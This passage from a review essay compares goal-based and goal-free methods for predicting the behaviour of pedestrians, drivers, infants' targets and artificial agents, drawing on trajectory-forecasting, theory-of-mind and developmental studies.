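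The tally fails when the roadwork appears, because it has no entry for a blocked sidewalk. A network trained on many different maps can do better. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a network built to predict the behavior of artificial agents moving around small grids. One part summarizes an agent's past episodes, another summarizes the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do. ToMnet has no built-in planner or formula for inferring rewards.

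In the first experiment, each agent had fixed random tendencies, such as nearly always moving left. After ToMnet was trained on 1,000 such agents, its predictions closely matched the exact Bayesian answer. It did worse on agents from a population whose tendencies differed from the training population's, as Bayesian inference does when its prior is wrong.

The next agents had goals. Each grid had randomly placed walls and four objects, and each agent planned the best route given its reward for each object and its penalty for moving. From past episodes, ToMnet predicted the agent's next move on a new grid and which object it would end up taking. In one version, a fifth of the agents had a very high penalty for moving and usually took the closest object. When a past episode showed an agent going out of its way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for orange again from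 anywhere on the grid. It predicted a repeat with less confidence when the agent had taken the nearest object. An observer who reasoned about goals and effort would draw the same distinction.

So a network can reproduce goal inference on new maps without a goal variable. But Rabinowitz and colleagues generated the new grids by the same random process as the training ones, and the agents were programs that planned perfectly. The results show that a network can learn the mapping, but not that a network trained on people would learn it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) warns that deep networks may solve tasks about other minds by shortcuts. The tally of steps is such a shortcut, and on an open street its forecasts can't be distinguished from those of a model that reasons about shops.

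Another limitation is that a next-step predictor doesn't output probabilities for the goals a person might have. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) raises this problem with end-to-end networks. It keeps an explicit model of agents' goals and beliefs and uses a network to speed up the inference.

### Scripts as programs

Some behavior is regular enough to write down as a rule. Jha and Huang's paper gives the example of a pedestrian waiting for the green light and then crossing, which an onlooker can predict without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Their forecaster, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), looks for such rules in the form of short computer programs.

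ROTE gives a language model a record of what someone has done so far and asks for Python programs that would have done the same. In the main experiments it collects 30 of them. Each program $\lambda$ predicts one action in each situation, and a small error probability $\epsilon$ allows for departures from the script. Bayes' rule then weights the programs:

$$P(\lambda \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(\lambda) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

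Here $o_i$ is what the person could observe at step $i$, and the prior $P(\lambda)$ is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text. An action that matches the program's prediction has probability $1-\epsilon$, and the other actions share $\epsilon$ equally. With six actions and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, a match has probability 0.9 and a miss has probability 0.02, so a single miss lowers a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted the step correctly. ROTE replaces programs that do very badly, runs the best ones from the current situation, and averages their predictions by weight. This is the same procedure as inverse planning, except that the hypotheses are programs instead of goals.

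Jha and colleagues tested it in three settings. In the first, ten hand-written programs moved around a grid containing walls and colored blocks. Some patrolled back and forth or in an L shape, while others searched for the shortest path to a block and carried it somewhere. In the second, ten people acted out the same ten routines in their own way. The third was a household simulator called Partnr, in which language-model agents did chores. The task there was to predict which of 19 tools, such as "pick" or "place", an agent would use next.

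ROTE was more accurate in every setting than behavior cloning, asking a language model directly for the next action, and *AutoToM* (2025), which automates inverse planning by having a language model propose the relevant goals and beliefs. The table gives the best accuracy for each method that used a language model, and the accuracy of random guessing.

| Setting | Random guessing | AutoToM | Direct prompting | ROTE |
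|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted players, several steps ahead | 17% | 20% | 34% | 52% |
| Human players, several steps ahead | 17% | 16% | 18% | 33% |
| Household simulator, next tool | 5% | 5% | 33% | 54% |

AutoToM did about as well as guessing in two of the three settings. It scored zero in every setting with two of the three language models, which suggests that it did not run properly with models this small (8 to 16 billion parameters). So these results are poor evidence that scripts beat inverse planning. A planner written specifically for the grid world, like those of Zhi-Xuan or Baker, would have taken work to write but would have been a much stronger baseline.

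The comparison with people is more informative. Another 25 participants watched 20 steps of a human player's game and predicted the next five. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as the participants, even though they had also seen three earlier games by the same player and ROTE had not. ROTE did better on some repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. The participants did much better on some tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but also on patrolling the grid clockwise, which is as routine as any task in the set. The players were acting out routines the researchers had chosen, which favors a method that looks for routines. People choosing their own actions might have been harder to predict this way.

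After observing a scripted player for 20 steps, ROTE also predicted the same player's actions on a different grid, using the programs it already had. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the other methods, though less accurate than on the original grid. Running a program takes little compute, so long forecasts require far less compute than with methods that query a language model at every step.

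### Whether a script contains a goal

In one of the paper's illustrations, a household robot picks up a toy, which could be part of either tidying the bedroom or putting toys on chairs. When the robot sets the toy on a chair, ROTE shifts most of the weight to a script called "bringing toys to chairs". That sounds very much like a goal, because the robot is acting to bring about a state of affairs in which toys are on chairs.

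Whether the program contains a goal depends on how it is written. One version might look up where the toys and chairs are and find a path between them, while another might list the moves in order. Both fit the observations equally well, but if someone moved the chairs, the second would still predict a trip to where they used to be. Three of the ten hand-written players in the grid world use a standard path-finding algorithm to reach a target. A program that fully reproduced one of them would need a target and a way to plan a route to it, which are the parts of a goal-based forecaster, with the goal written into the code. A program that reproduced the left-right patroller would need only a rule for turning around at walls.

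The sample programs that Jha and colleagues print are closer to the patroller. In the grid-world program, the agent picks up a block if it is standing on one with empty hands, and otherwise moves in a random open direction. In the household program, the agent explores whenever it can. Neither program contains a final state that the agent is trying to reach. Jha and colleagues also found that household forecasts got worse when they made the language model write programs with a fixed set of internal states. They suggest that traditional inverse planning may suit such situations better.

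ROTE predicts only actions, not beliefs or desires. But on a view that goes back to the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Gilbert Ryle, a belief is a disposition to act in certain ways. If that is right, Jha and colleagues argue, then predicting someone's internal decision-making states and how they change is functionally equivalent to inferring their beliefs. They leave open whether ROTE's programs resemble the way people think about one another's minds.

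The same argument could extend to goals, but the forecaster would have to meet a high standard, which is to get dispositions right. A disposition includes what someone would do in situations that haven't come up, such as the one where the chairs have moved. The program that lists moves has the robot's dispositions wrong, even though it has predicted every step correctly so far.

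## Evidence from the movement of pedestrians and cars

Knowing a person's goal improves a forecast of her movement only when her current motion is consistent with several paths and the goal helps identify which one she will take. For example, a woman approaching a café takes the same steps for the next few seconds whether she plans to go in or walk past, so knowing her plan doesn't improve a forecast of those steps. How often the goal helps depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches and how many ways she could go. Researchers can measure both using recordings of pedestrians and drivers.

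### Five seconds on an open path

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared neural networks with the constant-velocity model on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. Each model received 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The networks trained on four scenes and predicted paths in the fifth, while the constant-velocity model needed no training and used only the last two positions. The constant-velocity forecasts were off by 0.39 meters on average, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 meters for the two best networks that made a single forecast.

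Part of the explanation is that the networks had learned the layout of their training scenes. In one scene, Hotel, most people walked up and down the picture, while in the other four most walked across it. A basic network trained on those four was off by 1.59 meters in Hotel. Its error fell to 0.45 meters when Schöller and colleagues gave it movements instead of positions, and to 0.30 meters when they also rotated the training paths at random. The constant-velocity model, which can't learn a layout, was off by 0.27 meters in Hotel.

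The networks also gained very little from the extra information they received. Cutting the observed history to a single movement left their errors almost unchanged. Even giving them the true future paths of the twelve nearest pedestrians didn't help, so interactions between pedestrians were either too complex for the networks to use or too minor to matter on average.

Destinations may also add little to a five-second forecast, because the direction of a person's last step already reflects where she is going. The result shows that a model with no goals, no map and almost no memory could match the best networks of its day. It doesn't show that destinations are useless, because none of those networks received one.

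Later networks did better, though it is hard to say by how much. Many papers let a forecaster make 20 guesses and count only the closest. Under this rule, Schöller and colleagues added random noise to the direction of the constant-velocity forecast and got an error of 0.28 meters. On the same five scenes, Mangalam, An and colleagues reported 0.18 meters for their network, Y-net, in *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting*. The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. An older network, Social GAN, had an error of 0.32 meters in the first comparison, which used an improved version of it, and 0.58 meters in the second.

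Y-net predicts where a person will end up before it predicts her path. In forecasts of 4.8 seconds, this gave it almost no advantage over AgentFormer, a network that doesn't predict the endpoint first. Both had an average error of 0.18 meters, and at the end of the forecast Y-net's error was 0.27 meters and AgentFormer's was 0.29.

### Predicting the endpoint first

Endpoint-first forecasters divide the problem in two:

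$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{past}) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid \text{past})\; P(\text{path} \mid e, \text{past})$$

Here $e$ is the person's position at the end of the forecast. Mangalam and colleagues justify the division by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. A walker knows where she is going but the forecaster doesn't, and neither of them knows whether a cyclist will make her stop on the way.

Y-net starts with an overhead picture of the scene and labels each part as pavement, road, tree and so on. It uses the labels and the person's recent positions to compute a map of how likely she is to be at each spot when the forecast ends. It draws possible endpoints from this map and, in long forecasts, a halfway point for each one. A second part of the network fills in the rest of the path. Unlike Kitani's planning model, which also used labeled ground, Y-net learns both the endpoints and the paths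 directly from recordings and has no reward function.

This design seems to help more as forecasts get longer. Mangalam and colleagues tested their version, Y-net, on drone footage of the Stanford campus, predicting 30 seconds of movement from five seconds of observation. The closest of Y-net's 20 forecasts was off by an average of 48 pixels, compared with 72 for PECNet, an earlier endpoint-first network. Y-net's lead kept growing as they extended the forecast to a minute. However, PECNet doesn't use an image of the scene, so Y-net's lead may be due more to the image than to the use of endpoints. A version of PECNet that forecast five seconds at a time, using its own output as the next input, was off by 261 pixels as its errors compounded.

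Da Silva Martins, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle (2025) made a more direct comparison in *VISTA* by removing the endpoint from their own network. Over 4.8 seconds, the error of the closest of 20 forecasts rose from 7.9 to 25.8 pixels. Much of this increase may come from losing variety among the forecasts rather than from losing information about goals. VISTA produces different forecasts by drawing different endpoints, so without endpoints its 20 forecasts are probably all the same, and the closest is no better than the others. Averaged over all 20 forecasts, the complete network's error was 28.4 pixels, slightly higher than the 25.8 pixels without endpoints.

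So the endpoints mainly gave VISTA a good spread of guesses, which is useful to a robot that has to stay clear of every likely path. But a spread of guesses doesn't require modeling goals, since the constant-velocity model with random noise had already produced one without them.

### What a known goal is worth

Indoors, people turn, stop and set off again much more often. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* (Burns, Khanum and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different kinds of information help predict people's paths indoors. Nine women wore camera glasses while they completed 540 everyday tasks, such as turning on a sink or opening a fridge, in ten buildings at Stanford University. They knew the buildings but not the purpose of the study. A neural network then predicted their paths five seconds ahead.

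Burns and colleagues trained versions of the network with different inputs. The best version without a goal used the wearer's motion, a map of obstacles, labels for objects such as doors and sinks, and the points she had looked at. They then added the position where her current task would end, and finally part of the shortest path to it. The table gives the median error in meters.

| Information | All cases | Steady walking | Turning | Speeding up | Slowing down |
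|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.77 | 0.34 | 1.17 | 1.47 | 0.92 |
| Motion, scene and gaze | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus the true goal | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| The same, plus a shortest path to the goal | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Burns and colleagues took the goal from the recording of what the wearer did next, which a forecaster in use could not have. The table therefore measures how much knowing a goal helps, but it does not show whether a forecaster could infer the goal in time.

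In steady walking, assuming constant velocity predicted people's paths nearly as well as the network with motion, scene and gaze data, and even adding the true goal reduced the error by only another five centimeters. This helps explain the earlier results from open paths. Burns and colleagues cite a study in which 83 percent of people's outdoor strides were steady, compared with 51 percent indoors. A test made up mostly of steady walking will make goals look unimportant because most of its cases can be predicted without them.

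The goal helped most when people were slowing down, where it cut the error by two-thirds. Someone approaching a sink is about to stop, and the network can use the sink's position to predict where. The goal helped much less when people were speeding up, because knowing that someone will walk to the fridge does not reveal when she will set off. The shortest path helped when people were turning or speeding up, because it indicates which way they will go first.

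The full value of goal information is probably larger than the drop in error from 0.45 to 0.32 meters, because the network with the 0.45-meter error already had gaze data, which reveals part of the goal. People tended to look at the sink or the fridge as they approached it. Adding gaze to a network that had only acceleration data cut its error for slowing down by 29 percent.

The scoring, by contrast, tends to increase the measured benefit of supplying the goal. Burns and colleagues generated 16 paths for each case and scored their average. If half of the paths turn left and half turn right, their average goes straight ahead, where nobody is likely to walk. Supplying the goal removes this problem. A score based on the probability of each path would penalize uncertainty less, so it might show a smaller benefit from the goal.

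Some error would remain even with perfect knowledge of the route. Eight of the women took the same route through a set of four tasks, and their paths still differed from the average path by about 0.17 meters.

### Inferring the intention

In practice, a forecaster has to infer a person's goal and will sometimes get it wrong. *Gaze2HOI* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inferred goals still help. Its system observes a person's hands for one second through camera glasses and predicts how the hands and nearby objects will move during the next second.

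It first uses a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, to describe what each hand is about to do. The description names the action, the object, the part of the object, the purpose and the target. If the person is about to put something down, the model also marks the destination in the picture. In 82 percent of test cases, the model got the whole description right and marked any destination within 100 pixels of the true one. Without gaze data, it did so in 73 percent. Another network uses the description to predict where the hand and the object will touch, and a third generates the movements.

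Ma and colleagues ran the same movement network without intentions, with inferred intentions and with true intentions. The average error for hands was 6.5 centimeters without intentions, 4.2 with inferred intentions and 3.7 with true ones, so inference provided most of the benefit of knowing the true intentions. It was harder to forecast where people would put objects down. The forecast ended within five centimeters of the object's real resting place in 19 percent of cases without intentions, 45 percent with inferred intentions and 96 percent with true ones. The last figure is high, as expected, because the true intention includes the destination.

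However, the version without intentions is a weak baseline. The movement network trained with intentions and went without them only some of the time, so removing them takes away an input it was built to use. Forecasters designed to work without intentions did better. USST had a hand error of 5.9 centimeters, and ObjectForesight put objects in the right place 42 percent of the time. With inferred intentions, the network's hand error was still 30 percent lower than USST's, but its placement rate was less than three percentage points higher than ObjectForesight's.

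These forecasts reach only one second ahead, much less than the 4.8 seconds over which assuming constant velocity worked so well. The length of a forecast matters less than the number of different things the person might do before it ends. Someone with a hand hovering over a kitchen counter can do far more things in one second than a pedestrian in the middle of a long sidewalk can do in five.

### Driving models without destinations

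Drivers also have choices at every junction and gap in traffic. Some forecasters for self-driving cars represent those choices explicitly, but the forecasters in two of the largest studies did well without doing so.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models at the self-driving company Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving. Each model predicts the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds from five seconds of observation. Its inputs are the road users' past movements, a map of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It builds the forecast step by step, predicting one small movement per road user at each step. It has no variable for a destination or an intended maneuver.

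It can still forecast different maneuvers. Baniodeh and colleagues generated 64 possible futures for a scene and grouped them into 12, so one group might have a car yield and another might have it go first. The model represents these alternatives only by generating them. As the computing power used for training increased, the loss fell according to the formula

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $b$ is negative, and $L_\infty$ is a level that more computation alone would not get below. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this floor comes mainly from limited data, overlapping examples and a simplified description of each scene. Unknown destinations could contribute too, because no amount of training can reveal a turn that nothing in the previous five seconds gave away.

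The model needed a destination when it had to drive. Baniodeh and colleagues trained it further, also giving it a planned route for Waymo's own car. The extra training used at most about a thousandth of the computation of the original training. In simulated driving, models with more of the original training then failed less often. The models learned most of what they needed to follow a route by predicting traffic without being given one.

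In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025) used a similar design at Cruise, another self-driving company. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 120 million segments of human driving. The models received past movements and a map, again with no destination or route.

Huang and colleagues also compared DriveGPT with a goal-based network, Motion Transformer (MTR), on a public set of Waymo recordings. MTR starts from a list of "intention points", typical endpoints found by grouping the places where recorded road users ended up. Both networks processed the scene in the same way. When DriveGPT was trained only on the public recordings, its closest forecast was off by 0.53 meters on average, compared with 0.61 for MTR. Training it first on Cruise's much larger collection lowered the error only to 0.52 meters, so the extra data explains little of the advantage.

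DriveGPT did worse on a second measure, mean average precision, which is higher when a forecaster gives the most probability to the future that actually happens. Huang and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up because DriveGPT computes the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities of many small steps. They suggest adding a separate output that estimates the probability of each whole path. That might solve the problem without adding a goal to the model.

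*PlanTRansformer* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026) instead adds more goal information to MTR. Its network takes as input the lanes that each vehicle could reach and a command such as "left", "right" or "straight". During training, the commands for other road users are based on what they later did, and training gradually removes these commands. In the forecasting test, every command is "unknown". The table compares both designs with MTR, using the results in each paper.

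| Forecaster | Goal information | Distance error compared with MTR | Precision compared with MTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveGPT, public recordings only | None | 13% lower | 10% lower |
| PlanTRansformer | Reachable lanes, and commands in training | 1.5% lower | 4.3% higher |

The two papers used different test recordings and slightly different versions of the precision score, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The design without goals reduced the distance error much more, while the one with more goal information was better at predicting which future was likely. A smaller experiment by Selzer and Flohr had a similar result. Adding only the commands raised precision from 0.347 to 0.353 but slightly increased the distance error.

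Selzer and Flohr also had the network plan the self-driving car's path, this time with a command for that car. Five seconds ahead, the planned position was 2.34 meters from where the human driver had been. For GameFormer, an earlier planner, the distance was 2.70 meters when Selzer and Flohr retrained it and 2.45 in its originally published results. The command may account for some of the improvement, but the two planners differ in many other ways.

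Forecasting other drivers at these distances therefore does not require an explicit goal. Large models trained on past movements and maps predict the real path at least as closely as models that use explicit goals. Goal information seems more useful for assigning probabilities to the possible maneuvers, though the gains so far are small.

### From an endpoint to a value

The word "goal" means something different in almost every one of these systems. Da Silva Martins and colleagues define it as the final position of the trajectory. In a 4.8-second forecast, the "goal" of the woman walking to the café is a patch of sidewalk about six meters ahead of her, which she is not trying to reach. The formula behind endpoint-first forecasting would work just as well for a billiard ball, because it is always possible to predict a moving object's final position first and its path second.

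When the woman turns back at the roadwork, a forecaster of this kind would move its "goal" west with her, although she is still going to the café. Endpoints match goals more often in longer forecasts, because more journeys finish within them. In a one-minute forecast, the endpoint could be the café door.

The people in the Stanford study had real goals, at least during the experiment. A woman on her way to turn on a sink would still go there if someone blocked the direct route. Gaze2HOI's descriptions go further by including an action's purpose as well as its target. In one mistake, the system predicted that a person would put down an object they were about to shake. Commands such as "left" are less like goals, because drivers usually turn left to get somewhere else.

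None of these variables represents a value. Someone might walk to a café because they promised to meet a friend there or because they like its cheap coffee. If the path is the same in both cases, a forecaster loses no accuracy by failing to distinguish them. Training on paths favors learning the difference only if that difference eventually changes where people go.

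## How people predict one another, and when habit does the work

The largest driving models learned to forecast traffic from thousands of hours of recordings. People predict one another from much less data, often in places they have never seen. Many psychologists think people do this by inferring goals. Much of the evidence comes from showing people dots moving around a maze.

### Dots in a maze

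In 2009, Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning as a theory of human judgment by showing 16 people short animations of a dot in a simple maze. They told the viewers that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. The wall in the middle was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others, so the same path around it could be necessary or needlessly long.

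Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. Three were inverse planners: one with a single fixed goal, one with a goal that could change on the way, and one with a fixed goal and a possible stop before it. The fourth was a simple heuristic that picked whichever place the dot had last moved toward. In a second experiment, viewers saw the whole path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. In a third, they predicted the path it would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments.

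| Model | Judging the goal on the way | Judging it afterwards | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic came within 0.01 of the best inverse planner. The two gave similar ratings for most of the animations, because a dot that moves straight toward something is usually going there. They differed when the dot walked around a wall that had a gap in it and then moved in a direction that suited A and B equally well. Viewers rated A almost twice as likely as B, since a dot going to B would have used the gap. The heuristic no longer took the gap into account, so it rated them about equal.

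Only the third of the three experiments is about forecasting. Its 23 participants saw the alien take up to four complete paths to a single marked goal. They then rated two possible paths from a new start, a direct one and one that passed through a particular spot. If the alien had earlier gone out of its way to pass through that spot, participants expected it to go there again. If it had passed through the spot only because it lay on a direct route, they expected the alien to go straight to the goal. A forecaster that counted only visits to the spot would have made the same prediction in both cases.

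These fits are impressive, but no single model produced them all. The changing-goal model was best at matching people's judgments of goals but poor at matching their predictions. The model with a possible stop matched predictions well but was poor at matching judgments of goals made afterwards. Baker and colleagues also fitted the models' settings separately for each experiment. The viewers knew from the start that they were watching intelligent aliens with goals, so the experiments show how people reason about goals when prompted, but not how often they do so unprompted.

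A year earlier, Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum had compared inverse planning with motion cues more directly in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*. Twenty people watched a red dot and a green dot and judged whether each was approaching or avoiding the other. In three of the seven mazes, the dots moved identically and only the position of the gaps in the wall differed, yet people's judgments changed. In one maze, they couldn't tell whether the red dot's move toward the green one was an approach or an escape. When the gap was on the other side, they judged the same move to be an approach. The planning model's answers shifted in much the same way, while the motion-cue model gave the same answer for all three.

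The motion-based model's result was almost inevitable because it couldn't plan a path around a wall. The comparison rules out motion by itself as an explanation of people's judgments. The study didn't include a model that had learned which movements go with which layouts, as the neural networks in earlier sections did, and that would have been a harder test.

### What infants expect

Infants can't follow a cover story about aliens, so their expectations are better evidence of what people do unprompted. Researchers usually measure these expectations by how long infants look at an event, assuming that infants look longer at events that surprise them.

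In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues repeatedly showed infants a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Then they took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way showed no such difference.

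In Amanda Woodward's *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach* (1998), infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for either a ball or a teddy bear. The toys then swapped places. Infants as young as five months looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the same toy, as if they expected it to keep reaching for that toy. They did not seem to expect this of a mechanical claw.

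Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-Month-Old Infants Infer the Value of Goals from the Costs of Actions*, tested whether infants can also work out which of two goals someone prefers. An animated character reached both goals equally often but took on harder obstacles for one of them. The infants then expected it to choose the goal it had worked harder for, which they could not have predicted by counting its past successes. The result held whether the difficulty came from the height of a wall, the width of a gap or the steepness of a slope. *Dangerous Ground* extends the result to danger, finding that infants of 12 to 15 months judged how much a character valued a goal by how far it could have fallen on the way there, even though it never fell.

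These experiments used different displays and methods, so their results are hard to compare with one another or with those of a computer model. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) turned many of the same ideas into short animations of shapes moving around a grid. It shows an infant or a program eight videos of a character behaving consistently, then one with either an expected or a surprising ending.

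In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 11-month-olds over video calls. In the main experiment, 58 infants were tested on six tasks and showed the expected surprise in two. They looked longer when a character abandoned its usual object for another one, though this effect was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$). They also looked longer when a character that had always moved efficiently took a needless detour. A smaller experiment had found the same two effects. The infants showed no reliable difference in the other four tasks, including one on whether a preference belongs to one character or to all of them. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that some tasks were confusing for other reasons. For example, one involved a key, and the infants may not have understood what it did.

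They also tested three neural networks based on ToMnet, the network that had learned to predict artificial agents on new grids, after training them on thousands of simpler videos from the same world. All three predicted efficient movement, more strongly than the infants did, but none predicted that a character would stick with its object. One predicted that it would return to the same place, and the other two made no prediction either way. None of the networks resembled the infants overall. A hypothetical baseline that showed no surprise at any video matched the infants better than any of the networks did, partly because the infants' effects were so small.

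### Later results on the benchmark

Programs can take a much larger version of the test, in which they pick the more surprising ending from each pair of videos. The table shows the percentage of pairs that four programs got right, where guessing would get 50 percent.

| What the program has to expect | Behavior cloning | Video transformer | IRENE | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A character keeps preferring the same object | 26.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
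| Preferences belong to individual characters | 48.7 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| A character settles for another object if its favorite is out of reach | 76.9 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Characters move efficiently | 88.8 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| A character uses a tool only when it needs to | 67.0 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

The inverse planner comes from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022). The planner estimates which objects each character prefers and how efficiently the character moves, and it updates both estimates after every video. If the favorite object is walled off, the planner removes it from the possible goals and divides its probability among the rest. It treats a movement as surprising when the character's apparent goal or efficiency suddenly changes, or when the model as a whole can't account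 for the movement.

Behavior cloning scored well below chance on the first task because it wrongly learned that a character goes back to where it went before. The video transformer, a newer kind of network, learned that characters prefer particular objects but treated one character's preference as everyone's. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* reports that this network matches infants more closely than the earlier ones did but tends to rely on quirks of its training videos. In *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) built IRENE to represent each scene as a set of related objects. It was much better than the video transformer at telling characters apart, but no better than guessing at the basic preference task.

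The comparison in the last column favors inverse planning. The planner's designers built in the rules of the grid, including what keys do, and tuned its measure of surprise on synthetic videos. Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their own comparison because those videos resembled the test and because it scored surprise differently. But they gave IRENE, like the planner, a clean list of objects and positions, so the planner's advantage can't come only from not having to identify these from video.

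*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) then added eight harder tasks with several characters, who copy, help and hinder one another or act on false beliefs. The paper's network, trained to predict the next frame of a video, beat the earlier neural baselines on the old benchmark but did poorly on the new tasks.

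All of these networks were small and learned only from the benchmarks' own animations, while an 11-month-old has spent months watching people. So the scores are weak evidence about what a network could learn from more experience, but better evidence that a built-in model of goals helps a system learn more from little data.

### Predicting without asking why

People can infer goals, but they may not do so every time they make a prediction. They also know a great deal about which actions tend to follow which. In *People Accurately Predict the Transition Probabilities Between Actions*, Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir (2021) asked participants how likely people are to go from one action to another. The answers agreed well with the actual rates in large naturalistic datasets. Someone with this knowledge can predict that a person chopping vegetables will soon be cooking, using much the same method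 as a next-step predictor.

However, this knowledge may depend on understanding goals. People chop vegetables in order to cook them, and someone who understands that could estimate how often cooking follows chopping without having counted. Accurate ratings show that people know the transitions, but not how they came to know them.

Longer sequences of behavior can be just as predictable. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people store familiar situations as *scripts*. Their famous example is the restaurant, with its fixed roles, such as customer and waiter, and its scenes of entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Once the woman on the street is inside the café, anyone who knows the script can predict that she will order and pay. They can predict the barista's behavior even more easily from her role alone, whether she loves coffee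 or just wants her shift to end.

Schank and Abelson didn't think scripts were enough, which is why plans and goals are in the title too. If the café's card reader breaks, the script doesn't cover what happens next, but an observer who knows that the woman badly wants coffee can predict that she will look for cash.

In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Tomer Ullman and Ilona Bass (2024) argue that observers notice when someone is acting automatically. This would be useful because a person acting automatically is easier to predict from routine and less likely to respond sensibly to something new. ROTE, which forecasts people's behavior with short programs, uses this idea that much of what people do is easier to predict as a routine than as a plan.

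The philosopher Kristin Andrews has made the broadest case against treating beliefs and desires as central to everyday prediction. In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), she argues that people predict one another in many ways, often using methods simpler than working out what someone believes and wants. They expect a friend to be late because she is always late, a shy colleague to skip the party because he is shy, and drivers to stop at a red light because that is the rule. She argues that people consider someone's reasons mostly to explain behavior, especially behavior that surprised them.

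People clearly do all these things, but the examples leave unclear whether traits and norms replace goals or summarize them. Calling the colleague "shy" suggests something about what the colleague wants to avoid, and calling someone "honest" comes close to naming a value. An observer who expects the woman to turn up at the café because she keeps her promises doesn't need to work out her route or her reasons for going, but is still relying on something she cares about. So an observer can also predict behavior from a person's values without modeling her goal on that occasion.

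### The logical problem

Researchers on animal minds have long worried that whenever a person or an animal makes a prediction that seems to require reading someone's mind, another explanation will be available. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the *logical problem* in *Mindreading Animals* (2011).

*Chimpanzees Know What Conspecifics Do and Do Not See* (Brian Hare and colleagues, 2000) reports a classic experiment. A low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one, and preferred food that a barrier hid from its rival. It may have understood that the dominant chimpanzee couldn't see the food, or it may have learned to avoid food when a dominant chimpanzee has a clear line of sight to it. A chimpanzee that infers what its rival sees must do so from something observable, such as that line of sight, so one that responds to the line of sight directly will behave the same way.

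A behavior reader, which predicts actions directly from cues, can match a mind reader, just as a neural network can match an inverse planner. More successes with familiar cues therefore can't show which kind of reader a predictor is.

A new cue might distinguish a mind reader from a behavior reader. A behavior reader that has never seen how others act in the presence of the cue has no basis for a prediction, but a mind reader could still make one if it had learned from its own experience how the cue affects what one can see. Atsushi Senju, Victoria Southgate and colleagues (2011) tested this with blindfolds in *Do 18-Month-Olds Really Attribute Mental States to Others?* Some infants wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore one that looked the same but was see-through. Then they all watched a woman put on a blindfold while a puppet took away a toy she had seen it hide. Infants who had worn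 the opaque blindfold looked toward the old hiding place, as if expecting her to reach there, but those who had worn the see-through one did not. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) got a similar result from great apes, using a barrier instead of a blindfold.

Lurz objects to this design because the infant could have learned that the opaque cloth blocks a clear line to things, and then applied to the woman a rule it already had about clear lines. But the rule is getting more abstract, and at some point it is fair to ask how it differs from an idea of seeing.

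Even a simple behavioral rule can require a goal. The most obvious rule for the jumping circle is that things take the shortest available path to wherever they are going, and applying it requires a destination, which is a goal. Gergely and Csibra drew the same conclusion. Baker and colleagues describe Gergely and Csibra's proposal as a *teleological stance*, in which an infant relates an action, its surroundings and a goal without attributing any mental state. The goal is just a point or an object in the scene, so an infant who reads only behavior could still use goals to forecast.

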